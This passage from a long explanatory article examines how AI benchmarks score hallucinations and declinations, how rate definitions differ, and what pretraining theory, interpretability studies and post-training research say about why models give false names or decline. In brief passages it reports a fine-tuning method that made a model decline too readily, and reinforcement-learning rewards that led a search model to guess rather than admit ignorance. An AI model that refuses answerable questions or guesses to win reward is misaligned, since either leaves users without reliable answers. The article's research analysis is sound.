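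Other declinations, such as those that protect someone's privacy, have nothing to do with missing knowledge. Lu and colleagues count replies as refusals if they say the information is "private", talk about safety rules or are off the subject. This hardly matters for invented people, but for real people it would combine refusals to share information with failures to recall it.

Wei and colleagues also grade a response as "not attempted" when the model asks which Obama the question is about. If the question is ambiguous, asking is the most helpful thing the model could do. Phrase matching could count "Which Obama do you mean?" as a hallucination because it contains no refusal phrase.

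A response can be empty, for instance because the model reached its output limit while still reasoning. Jackson and colleagues count an empty response as "not attempted", but a program that counts every incorrect response without a refusal phrase as a hallucination would include empty ones. Technical failures can also leave a question unanswered. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews it by hand. The firm says that questions blocked by every available provider may lower a model's score, though not materially.

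### Claude Fable 5 and blocked questions

Safety filters became a larger problem for test makers in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, separate programs screened each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and kept flagged prompts from reaching Fable 5. Most testers used Anthropic's programming interface and received a refusal when a prompt was flagged. They could count the refusal as a failure or turn on a "fallback" that sent the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

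Artificial Analysis (2026) used the fallback, so Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, and the firm included those answers in Fable 5's score. Its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now has three versions of Claude Fable 5.2 at the top, all labeled "Default Fallback".

Another testing company, Vals AI, published scores both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second. Its overall score across the company's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The filter mainly affected a few subjects, so an average over many subjects could easily hide its effect.

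A filter would affect a test of names in the same way as it affects GPQA Diamond, which doesn't test names. Suppose that, with no filter, a model would answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, answer 24% wrongly and decline 16%. A filter then blocks 100 questions that are no easier or harder than the rest. A second model takes those 100 and gets 50 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20.

| Treatment of the 100 blocked questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
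|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Count them as declinations | 54.0% | 21.6% | 24.4% |
| Let the second model answer them | 59.0% | 24.6% | 16.4% |
| Leave them out | 60.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |

Counting blocked questions as declinations makes Fable 5 look more cautious and less prone to hallucination, even though it is no better at declining questions it would get wrong. Using the fallback's answers to the blocked questions brings the rates close to their original values, but 30 of the 246 wrong answers then come from another model, so the rates are a fair measure of what a customer receives but a poor one of Fable 5's own recall.

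Leaving out the blocked questions restores the original rates only because the filter in this example blocks a typical sample of questions. A filter that blocked mostly biology questions would leave a test with little biology in it. On a set of questions about invented bacteria, such a filter could even improve the model's result, because declining is the right response to those questions and each blocked question would count as declined.

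## How the rates are calculated

A hallucination rate is a fraction calculated after a grader has sorted a model's responses. Benchmark makers agree that the numerator is the number of wrong answers, but they disagree about the denominator.

A model that is asked N questions gives C correct answers, W wrong answers and D declinations. If every response falls into one of these categories, N = C + W + D. Researchers use the term "hallucination rate" for three different fractions.

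| Rate | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Per question | W/N | How often a question gets a false answer |
| Per attempt | W/(C + W) | How often a specific answer is false |
| Per failure | W/(N − C) | How often a model without the right answer gives a false one |

The declination rate is usually D/N, the share of all questions that the model declined.

### Which benchmarks use which denominator

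OpenAI calculates each rate as a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Accuracy, the abstention rate and the "error rate", which OpenAI also calls the rate of hallucination, therefore add up to 100%.

Wei and colleagues report "correct given attempted", which is C/(C + W). Subtracting it from 100% gives the per-attempt rate, the share of attempts that were wrong. Robertson and colleagues report the per-attempt rate directly. They count the responses that do not fit the description of the person or thing in the question, and divide by all responses minus abstentions.

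Robertson and colleagues then check individual facts, but only in the responses that passed the first test. Their second rate divides the number of incorrect facts by the highest score the model could have reached. A model that recognises only famous names would have its facts checked mostly for those names, so it may seem to know its subjects in more depth than a model that also recognises obscure ones.

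Jackson and colleagues use the per-failure rate for AA-Omniscience. Wang and colleagues also use it, with all incorrect responses as the denominator.

Researchers can mix up the denominators even within one paper. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai et al., 2026) turned 2,000 Wikidata facts into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" It defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of wrong responses "out of non-refused queries", which is a per-attempt rate, and reports 22.4% for GPT-4o in English. But the same 22.4% appears in a breakdown where the wrong, correct and refused responses add up to about 100%, which would make it a per-question rate.

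Confusing the two rates makes little difference here because GPT-4o refused only about 2.5% of the questions. If 22.4% is the share of all questions, the per-attempt rate is about 23.0%. The error would be serious for a model that declines most questions.

### A worked example from 2024

The two rates can differ widely, as they did for three of the models that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. These models are long out of date, and their figures are here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

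| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61.4% | 98.4% |

For Claude 3 Haiku, the per-attempt rate is 19.6 divided by 24.7 (5.1 + 19.6), and the per-failure rate is 19.6 divided by 94.9 (100 − 5.1).

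Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the three on two of the measures and the highest on the other. It declined three quarters of the questions, so it gave few wrong answers in total, but about four in five of the answers it did give were wrong. The total number of wrong answers is useful for estimating how many false statements a model will add to a database, while the error rate among answers given is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have from Claude 3 Haiku.

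GPT-4o's per-failure rate of 98.4% is high mostly because the model almost never declined. A model that answers every question has a per-failure rate of 100%, whether it gets 5% or 95% of them right. GPT-4o mini had a per-failure rate of 99.0%, almost the same as GPT-4o's, although it answered only 8.6% of the questions correctly.

Wei and colleagues list GPT-4o's "correct given attempted" as 38.0%, which must be an error, because leaving declined questions out of the denominator can't push the share of correct answers below the overall 38.2%. The other figures for GPT-4o give 38.6%, and subtracting that from 100% gives the 61.4% in the table above.

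The per-attempt rate is useless on a test made up entirely of invented names. No answer can be correct, so C is zero and the per-attempt rate is 100% for any model that accepts even one name. The per-question and per-failure rates are identical on such a test because every question counts as a failure.

### Partial answers in AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues have a fourth category, so their formulas have an extra term. They write c for correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions:

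Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

A partial answer counts as a failure but not as a hallucination, which gives a lower hallucination rate than counting it as either wrong or correct. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 35 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 35/60, or 58%. If the 5 partial answers counted as wrong, the rate would be 40/60, or 67%. If they counted as correct, it would be 35/55, or 64%.

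The difference is probably small in practice. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (26% of the remaining 84%), and its correct and wrong answers together cover 38% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest attempt rate of any model was 42% and the next lowest 65%, so the 42% is almost certainly Claude 4.5 Haiku's. Partial answers presumably account for the four points between 38% and 42%.

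### How the rates determine one another

Without partial answers, every failure is either a wrong answer or a declination, so N − C equals W + D. The wrong and declined shares of failures then add up to 100%, so publishing both adds no information. For example, Claude 3 Haiku gave a wrong answer in 20.7% of its failures, so it declined in the other 79.3%. With partial answers, the two shares add up to slightly less than 100%.

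The two failure rates are more informative when both are shares of all questions, because both can then be low. Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the declination rate then add up to 100% (C/N + W/N + D/N = 100%), so any two of them determine the third. A single rate is enough to determine the other two only in extreme cases, such as 100% accuracy.

Readers can convert between the rates that different benchmarks use. If a test maker reports accuracy and a per-failure rate, multiplying the per-failure rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share answered wrongly. If the test maker reports a declination rate and the accuracy among attempts, the first step is to find the share of questions attempted.

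The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that on Google's benchmark, GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and had an "attempted accuracy" (the share of attempted questions answered correctly) of 64.3%. OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% and had an attempted accuracy of 58.2%. GPT-5 therefore attempted 86.7% of the questions and answered 55.7% of the total correctly. If every attempt was either right or wrong, it answered 31.0% of the total incorrectly. On the same assumption, o3 answered 57.1% correctly and 41.0% incorrectly.

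| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 35.7% | 70% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 41.0% | 1.9% | 41.8% | 96% |

GPT-5 has a lower hallucination rate than o3 on every measure, but the gap is 6 percentage points when the rate is calculated per attempt, 10 per question and 26 per failure. A company that wanted its new model to look much better than the old one would therefore prefer to report the rate per failure.

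### How learning more facts can raise the per-failure rate

The denominator of the per-failure rate is the set of questions the model failed, and that set changes whenever the model learns something.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly, and declines 30. After further training, it learns the answers to 20 more. How the rates change depends on how many of those 20 it had previously answered wrongly and how many it had declined.

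| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Learns 20 it used to decline | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| Learns 20 it used to get wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14% | 25% |

In the second row, the model gives 20 more correct answers and the same number of wrong answers. But its per-failure rate rises from 50% to 75%, because the denominator contains 20 fewer declinations.

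This can affect published rankings. In its current Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a weight of 5% to a second score, calculated by subtracting the per-failure hallucination rate from 100%. The model in the second row would gain 2 points on the index for its accuracy but lose 1.25 for its hallucination rate, which would cancel more than half of the gain from learning 20 facts.

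A second problem is that models with different accuracy fail different questions. A less accurate model fails many fairly easy questions, while a more accurate one fails a smaller, harder set made up largely of obscure facts. A difference between their per-failure rates may therefore partly reflect the difference in questions.

The harder questions that remain could raise or lower the rate. An obscure name may be easier for a model to recognise as unfamiliar. But OpenAI points out that a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence. If the same applies to names, a model with a little information about many people has more chances to misjudge its confidence.

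Faulty questions make the problem worse for highly accurate models. A model that could recall every fact in SimpleQA and answered every question would fail only on the roughly 3% of questions that are faulty. Those failures would all count as wrong answers, so its per-failure hallucination rate would be 100%.

The leading models are close enough to that point for the effect to be worth watching, though no real model has reached it. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has one of the lowest per-failure rates on the test, at 8%, but this rate does not measure how many facts it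 learned.

A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models failed. That requires each model's result on every question, but most leaderboards publish only totals.

### How a share of failures became a share of answers

Journalists often misread the per-failure rate. In *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the newsletter The Batch reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defined the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers".

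If 54% of the answers were correct, at most 46% could be incorrect, so 88% can't also have been incorrect. Reading "total answers" as attempts doesn't resolve the contradiction, because a model that was wrong in 88% of its attempts could have been right on at most 12% of the questions.

The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly, so it amounts to about 40% of all questions. Partial answers don't affect this calculation, because they are counted in both the 46% and the denominator that Jackson and colleagues use. The net score of 13 reported in The Batch confirms the result, since 54 minus 13 is 41.

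The same article gives Claude Opus 4.5 an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%. The mistake is much harder to notice here because the two figures add up to 101%, which looks like a rounding error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong per failure | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | about 40% | about 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | about 33% | about 43% |

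The two models' specific answers were about equally reliable, despite the gap between their rates of 88% and 58%. Claude Opus 4.5 declined much more often, and Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* incorrectly describes the 88% rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that definition would give every model a rate of 100%, since an incorrect attempt is a false response.

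TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* gives a better but still inexact explanation. It says that Gemini 3 Flash's hallucination rate of 91% does not mean that 91% of its answers are false, and that the rate covers situations in which the right response would have been "I don't know". But a model that guesses when it doesn't know will occasionally be right. Those lucky guesses count as correct answers and are excluded from the denominator, even though "I don't know" would have been the honest reply.

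When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer to a difficult question. That sentence compares wrong answers with correct ones across all questions, so it uses "hallucinate" in the per-question sense, which differs from the firm's hallucination rate. That rate can't be compared with accuracy this way. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88% is higher than its accuracy of 54%, yet it gave more correct answers than wrong ones.

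### Sampling error

A hallucination rate also depends on which questions happened to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the test maker could have asked. For results that are either yes or no, the standard error of a rate p measured on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

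Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% of 4,326 questions wrongly. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so the interval is 19.6% plus or minus 1.2 points. The per-attempt rate is 79.4%, and its margin is twice as wide, at plus or minus 2.4 points, because n is only the roughly 1,070 questions the model attempted. The number of attempts would also vary from sample to sample, but the formula is still a good approximation. The gap between the two rates is far too large to be sampling error.

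The per-failure rate gets noisier as models improve, because it is calculated from fewer failures. A model with 79% accuracy fails about 630 of the 3,000 questions in the current AA-Omniscience, so a per-failure rate near 57% has a margin of error of about 4 points. At 95% accuracy, the model would fail 150 questions, and a rate near 50% would have a margin of 8 points. Small differences between the best models on this measure will soon mean very little, unless the test maker adds harder questions.

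These margins assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gives. SimpleQA has a similar cluster of 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. Wrong guesses on all of them would add 2.75 points to a model's per-question rate, more than twice the margin calculated for Claude 3 Haiku.

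When two models take the same test, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and much of the noise cancels out. This works well for the per-question rate but doesn't carry over directly to the other two rates, because each model has its own sets of attempts and failures.

Repeating a test with the same questions does not reveal this kind of error. Jackson and colleagues did this ten times with some models and found that their net scores barely changed, which is good evidence that random variation in the replies is small.

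The formula also does not cover differences in settings, instructions or grading. OpenAI's declination rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA differs by eleven points from the rate Kalai and colleagues measured. The formula gives each figure a margin of only about 1.5 points, so differences in settings, instructions or grading probably account for most of the gap.

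## Why a model gives a wrong name or declines

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and readily produces wrong names. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, and most declining comes from this stage.

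Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, show the difference with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, and it continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with a sport, so naming one was a sensible continuation even with no information about Batkin. When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

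### The facts that pretraining cannot supply

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model gives false answers, even if its training text contains no errors. Their theorem covers "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern. For example, knowing many people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out someone else's.

The theorem assumes a simplified world in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text consists of N examples, each a question with a response. Every response is either the correct answer, always worded the same way, or "I don't know", which also counts as valid. Each person accounts for the same share of users' questions as of the questions in the training text.

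A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, s, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

Hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model departs from the frequencies in its training text. This is a per-question rate, since declinations count as responses but not as errors.

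Suppose the training text has 100 million examples that give a birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, which makes the second term about 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5 percentage points. If δ is zero, the model must give a false birthday at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues ignore the small terms and put the minimum at 20%.

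The false birthdays in this example are for people who never appear in the data. A model could memorise the birthdays of all 20 million people who appear once. Their number is used only to estimate how often unseen people will come up, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays collected so far belong to people who appear only once, about a fifth of the next batch will belong to people not yet seen.

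A model can only guess the birthday of someone whose birthday was not in its training text. The proof by Kalai and colleagues treats that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, because the model's output cannot depend on an answer it has never seen. Any guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They also describe a simple program that almost matches the limit. It memorises every answer in the training text. For anyone else, it declines at the rate found in that text and otherwise picks a day at random. Its error rate in the birthday example would be about 19.95%, plus a small allowance for sampling.

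Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem of wrong names. A model that imitates the text will decline about as often as the writers did, but the writers were admitting gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's.

The singleton rate is calculated by dividing by the number of examples, so a celebrity whose birthday appears a thousand times adds a thousand to the denominator. Country capitals have a singleton rate near zero, so the theorem sets no useful limit for them. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA pick obscure facts on purpose, so the 20% would not apply to them. The share of their questions that the training text never answered could be much higher.

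A low singleton rate does not guarantee few errors either. Titles of books and articles tend to appear in many places because authors publicise their work, yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### How a model can escape the limit

The limit applies only to a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and δ measures its failure to do so. Among all responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between how often the model gives one of them and how often one appears in the training text.

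Suppose the text in the birthday example never contains "I don't know", and a model learns every birthday in it and declines the other 20% of questions. This model is never wrong. But it outputs "I don't know" 20% of the time, compared with 0% in the text, so δ is 20 percentage points. This cancels the singleton rate and leaves no limit.

Pretraining keeps δ small because a model that departs from the text in this way predicts the next word less well. Post-training has other aims, and developers can use it to reward declining. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but it is calibration to the text. The model that declines a fifth of the questions could still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right.

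Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training very simple models, small enough to control, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and the year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share rose only half as fast, which is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose as well.

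They then deliberately raised miscalibration by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight set-ups. Repetition made the models more likely to produce facts they had learned well. This helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but a question about an obscure person fixes the subject, and repetition does not teach a model to decline.

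### Declining as the default response

Lindsey and colleagues looked for what inside Claude 3.5 Haiku stops it from naming a sport for Michael Batkin. They studied "features", patterns of internal activity that each seem to correspond to a concept, such as sports or first names. They replaced part of the model with an easier-to-read approximation to trace how features affect one another. Then they strengthened or weakened features in the real model to see whether its response changed as expected.

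"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" proposes that the assistant declines by default. A group of features labeled "can't answer" becomes active in any chat, and an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates these features more strongly. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers become active and suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

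On this account, a false answer is likely when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Batson co-wrote the study, so that question had an answer too. A benchmark would count both responses as failed recall, one wrong and one declined, and the difference seems to come from how familiar the name was.

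| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" features | Gives a false answer |
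| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" features a great deal | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the proposal, but in the third row, an artificial signal that Jordan's name was unfamiliar did not make the model decline. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features far more than they vary naturally, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their evidence comes from a handful of questions, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

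### Familiar and unfamiliar names in smaller models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had a model complete several facts about each. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they searched for features that separated the two groups in all four categories.

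One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to known names such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another responds to "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and to "Turquoise Submarine". It also responds to "Michael Joordan", so one extra letter in a famous name can activate it. Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and found that the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" ones less often.

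They then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the declination rate to nearly 100%. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered the rate slightly, and altering the model so that it could not produce the "unknown" signal lowered the rate a great deal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing signal to declining. The signal may also affect recall itself. Some parts of the model retrieve facts about a name, and they attend less to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to familiar names.

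The researchers produced these effects by adding a signal about twice as large as all the other activity at that point in the model. A signal that strong might make the model decline through a route it doesn't normally use. In October 2026, Che and Li tested this possibility in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* by keeping the same two features within their natural range.

The method tests a feature using pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Suppose a model declines 10% of the known-name questions and 70% of the unknown-name questions, a gap of 60 percentage points. Researchers then copy the feature's value from each unknown-name question into its known-name partner. If the declination rate for known names rises from 10% to 40%, copying the feature has reproduced half of the gap.

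In Gemma 2 2B, Che and Li found that copying either feature's value reproduced only a small fraction of the real gap. The "unknown" feature increased declining only when they pushed it beyond its natural range, where they saw the same strong effect as Ferrando and colleagues. When they ran the same kind of test on a signal for refusing instructions, natural values did have an effect, so the test can detect one.

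The "known" feature also did not improve recall. A model answers more accurately when a question uses a common name than when it uses a rare alias for the same thing. Copying the feature's value from the common-name question into the alias question did not restore the lost accuracy.

Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference in model activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this signal to questions about known names reproduced much of the declining seen with unknown names, but removing it from questions about unknown names had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had more effect than adding it. Models carry information about whether a name is familiar, and altering that information strongly enough changes whether they answer. But no one has yet found a single mechanism that accounts for ordinary declining, and the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku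 should be treated as a plausible outline.

### The kind of fact matters

A model can give a false answer to one question and decline to answer another, even when the names in both are equally unfamiliar. Lu and colleagues asked models 200 questions about invented names for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or the country where a landmark stands. They expected models to give false answers more often when the relation is "linear".

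A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single formula turns the numbers for any subject into something close to the numbers for the right answer. If s is the list for a landmark and o is the list for its country, the formula is

ô = Ws + b

where W and b are the same for every landmark. Lu and colleagues fitted W and b on three quarters of a set of real facts and tested them on the rest. Their score is the average of cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o), where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It shows how much closer the formula gets to the answer than the subject's own numbers were.

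In one of their examples, the relation between landmarks and countries scores 0.94, and the relation between companies and chief executives scores 0.62. A formula that works for every real landmark will also produce a country for a landmark that does not exist, so the model can give a plausible answer, such as "United States" for the invented Tedoso Hall. No such formula produces a chief executive for an invented company, so the model should be more likely to decline.

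The results fit this explanation. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was also 0.58 in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. For linear relations, wrong answers about real names were more often of the right type, such as a real country for a question about a country.

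When the models answered questions about real names, they were also right more often if the relation was linear. A test with many questions about countries would therefore probably produce more correct answers on real names and more false answers on invented names than a test about chief executives, even for the same model.

The correlation does not prove that the formula causes the false answers. A model may guess a country simply because there are only about 200 and a few of them are very common answers. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still predicted hallucination after they allowed for how concentrated the possible answers are, but they say they could not fully separate the two explanations.

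### Fame does not simply attract wrong answers

A model might also give a wrong name because it favors famous ones. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. For instance, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The model must choose one of the two names and cannot decline.

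Hu and colleagues tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2), each in two versions, one with less reasoning and one with more. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. They estimated each scientist's fame from the page views, length and external links of the scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but all eight versions made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest.

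| Model | Errors when the wrong scientist is more famous | Errors on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, less reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

This makes sense if fame matters mainly because models learn more about famous people. The deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, and a model is more likely to know it if that scientist is famous. Models also made fewer errors when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%.

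Many errors occurred even though the model knew the relevant facts. For each item, Hu and colleagues also asked one question about each scientist to check whether the model knew what it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning answered both correctly for 76.3% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those. These mistakes made up 60.7% of all its errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no version erred on more than 3.4% of the questions.

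A wrong name can therefore be a failure to use a fact that the model can recall in another context. Hu and colleagues suggest that strong associations, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, can override the deciding fact, but they did not examine the models' internals to confirm this. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have made its results look better.

### How post-training teaches a model to decline

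The simplest way to teach a model to decline is to train it on examples of declining. Google added such examples to Gemma 2's post-training data to encourage the model to decline rather than hallucinate, and Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers took a similar step.

Training a model to decline works better for some kinds of error than for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that do not. The researchers trained models to decline 1,000 questions that had led to the second kind of error, while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. A Llama model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of new questions that led to the first kind. Training directly on the first kind raised the 28% to only 33%.

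The false answer about Karpathy is probably the harder kind of error, since it drew on a real connection to deep learning. The internal activity behind such errors varies by subject, so a model has no common pattern to learn from. Training on examples of declining should therefore work better for names like Batkin's than for names a model has learned something about.

Training can also make a model decline too readily. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of matching fine-tuning data to what a model already knows. The model trained with one method, Recall Rewrite, declined most often in tests of factual accuracy. It also identified more of the unanswerable questions in a separate test, but this may be partly because it declines more readily in general.

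Post-training can also discourage declining. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and developers reward the good ones. Search-R1, a model that uses a search engine, was rewarded only for answers that exactly matched an answer key, so it never got a reward for answering "unknown". *Search Engines Never Say No (2026)* reports that it declined under 1% of a set of unanswerable questions and gave wrong answers to 94%, even after the search tool had refused to return results. The reward is a plausible cause, but perhaps not the only one, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2% in the same condition.

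### False facts that models learn from themselves

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new falsehoods, even when it rewards only correct answers. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the final answer. Suppose a user asks a model to name the highest mountain. The model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and answers "Mount Everest". The answer is right, so training makes the whole response more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

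In November 2026, Atmakuru and Goyal measured this effect in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions, one from QuALITY about long texts the models had recently been trained on and one from TriviaQA about general trivia. GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options.

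The researchers put these questions to nine saved versions of the model, one from before training and eight from during it. For each false statement, they compared how often the model chose it just before the training step that rewarded it and how often it did afterwards. As a control, they collected false statements from questions the models did not train on.

| Source of the false statements | Average rise, QuALITY | Average rise, TriviaQA |
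|---|---|---|
| Rewarded reasoning | 5.66 points | 4.01 points |
| Questions not used in training | 0.47 points | −0.13 points |

Across both sets, models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose a false statement after training rewarded it, compared with 0.17 points for the control. The rise is small for any one statement, but 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact.

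On TriviaQA, models learned false statements they later corrected about as strongly as those they left uncorrected. The effect was largest for the hardest questions. The training method compares several responses to the same question, and when only one or two are correct, it rewards those more strongly, along with any false statements in them. A second round of training did not generally remove the effect, and a common penalty that limits how far a model moves from its starting point reduced it by only about half a point.

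Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one option in each question with "None of the above", which was the correct choice. After training that rewarded a false statement, models chose this option 7.2 percentage points less often on average, with a drop for every model on both sets of questions. There was no consistent change for the control statements.

Rejecting a list of options is easier than saying "I don't know" to an open question, and the researchers warn that a model that chooses a false statement from a list would not necessarily produce it unprompted. But they also found that the models assigned a higher probability to writing the false statements when given no options. Some effect on ordinary answers is therefore likely, though the experiment does not show how many more wrong names a user would see.

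## What the rates show about knowledge and calibration

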